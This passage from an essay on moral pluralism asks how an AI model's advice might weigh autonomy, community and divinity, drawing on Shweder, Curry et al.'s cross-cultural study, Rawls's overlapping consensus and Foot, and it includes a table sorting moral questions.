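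From the standpoint of autonomy, the man's brother is harming him, has ignored requests to stop, and has no right to his company. The man should consider the pain that a break would cause their mother, but he has the right to decide whether to end the relationship.

From the standpoint of community, the relationship with his brother isn't his alone to end. As a son, an uncle and a younger brother, he has duties he didn't choose. If he cuts off his brother, their mother will have to hold two celebrations instead of one, and his nephews will lose an uncle. He could quietly refuse further loans and ask an aunt his brother respects to speak to him.

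From the standpoint of divinity, kinship is sacred. Most Indonesians are Muslims, and in a well-known saying the Prophet Muhammad warns that no one who severs the ties of kinship will enter paradise. Even if the man's brother has done nothing to deserve patience, the man then owes it to God to be patient with him.

The three answers become more alike as the harm gets worse. If the brother beat the man's children, the man's duties as a father would require him to keep his brother away, and many Muslim scholars allow believers to keep their distance from relatives who endanger them.

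A liberal can reply that autonomy leaves room for all of this, because the man can tell the chatbot that he is devout or wants peace in the family. But this reply treats his duty as a preference. He may think he is bound to his brother even when he would rather not be, and advice that starts from what he wants will miss that. Family duty isn't only an Eastern value, since one of the Ten Commandments tells Jews and Christians to honour their father and mother.

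The other two ethics also leave things out. Relatives have often told women with violent husbands to keep the family together, and clergy have told them that marriage is sacred. Shweder's argument is therefore a better reason to add considerations to a model's advice than to remove its concern for individual freedom. Researchers could test for the gap by counting how often models mention the claims of people other than the user, or a duty that the user didn't choose.

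### Between progress and custom

One position, between treating every liberal value as progress and treating every one as a local custom, is that nearly all societies share a moral core. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this idea on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and found 962 cases in which one of these behaviours was described as morally good or bad.

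In 961 of the 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although seven other passages showed that they approved of respecting property.

The evidence is less complete than 961 out of 962 suggests. The researchers found evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society, so more than a third of the 420 pairs of society and behaviour had none. They also counted a phrase such as "family loyalty" as approval, though few anthropologists would use that phrase for something people despised. Their theory predicts that purity is not a separate part of morality, so they didn't look for it, and the study can't show whether an ethic of divinity is universal.

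This shared core is not especially liberal. It gives the Indonesian man a reason to help his brother but little support for his right to set boundaries. It also doesn't rule out slavery, because a slaveholder can help his family, defend his group, respect his king and leave his neighbour's property alone, including his neighbour's slaves. The values that all societies have shared are therefore not enough to support the view that abolition was progress.

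The American philosopher John Rawls suggested another way to find common ground, an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. It differs from a truce, which either side might break once it became stronger. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied the idea to human rights and described Thai reformers who based their support for them on Buddhist non-violence. A model could tell a Buddhist, a Muslim and an atheist that torture is wrong and give each a reason they already accept.

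Rawls included only the doctrines he considered reasonable, roughly those that accept fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. He would therefore have left out a father's belief that his daughter is not his equal. Later, writing about relations between countries, Rawls allowed more variety. He thought liberal peoples should tolerate "decent" societies, which are hierarchical but consult their members and respect basic human rights, including freedom from slavery.

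A model could likewise give liberal answers to some questions and leave others open. Some philosophers hold a similar view of morality itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot thought that human nature limits what a good life can be, so some moral judgments are true for everyone, such as that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. She thought other moral disagreements might have no answer beyond each society's standards.

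The table sorts some examples.

| Question | Where it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should you help a brother who falls ill? | Shared core | No society in the study of 60 considered helping family wrong |
| May one person own another? | Overlapping consensus | Religious and secular thinkers now reject slavery on different grounds |
| May a husband beat his wife? | Overlapping consensus, still incomplete | Most people in very different countries answer "never" or close to it, but some still defend a husband's right to punish |
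| May a father forbid his adult daughter to take a job? | Liberal answer that many reject | The ban restricts her life against her will, but some people think her father has the authority |
| May a state imprison men for having sex with men? | Liberal answer that many reject | Prison injures men who have harmed nobody, but some people think that the act offends God |
| Should an eldest child take a job abroad when ageing parents need care? | Open | The child has good reasons both to go and to stay |
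| Should a guest wait for the host before eating? | Custom | A guest who follows a different rule in another country wrongs nobody |

Psychologists distinguish custom from morality by asking people whether an act would still be wrong in a place where everyone accepted it. Most people say that starting a meal before the host would be fine there but beating someone would not. But many people in Bhubaneswar thought it would be wrong anywhere for a widow to eat fish, partly because they believed it would offend her dead husband's spirit. The test shows how people classify a rule, and their classification may depend on a factual belief that others don't share.

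Another test is to ask whether the people a rule burdens reject it, and whether its defenders can answer them without relying on claims those people have good reason to doubt. Foot-binding does poorly, as does the ban on fish if the widow doesn't believe in the spirit. The eldest child's duty to stay does much better, because even a child who wants to leave can see the parents' need.

This test is not neutral, because it lets one person's objection count against a rule that everyone else accepts. That idea is liberal in the sense that it reflects a commitment to individual rights, although Wong, a relativist, also thinks a morality should be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. The father who forbids his daughter to work could refuse the test and say that the family's judgment should count, not hers. But he would have to tell her so, and if she asked why, he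 would need a reason she could accept.
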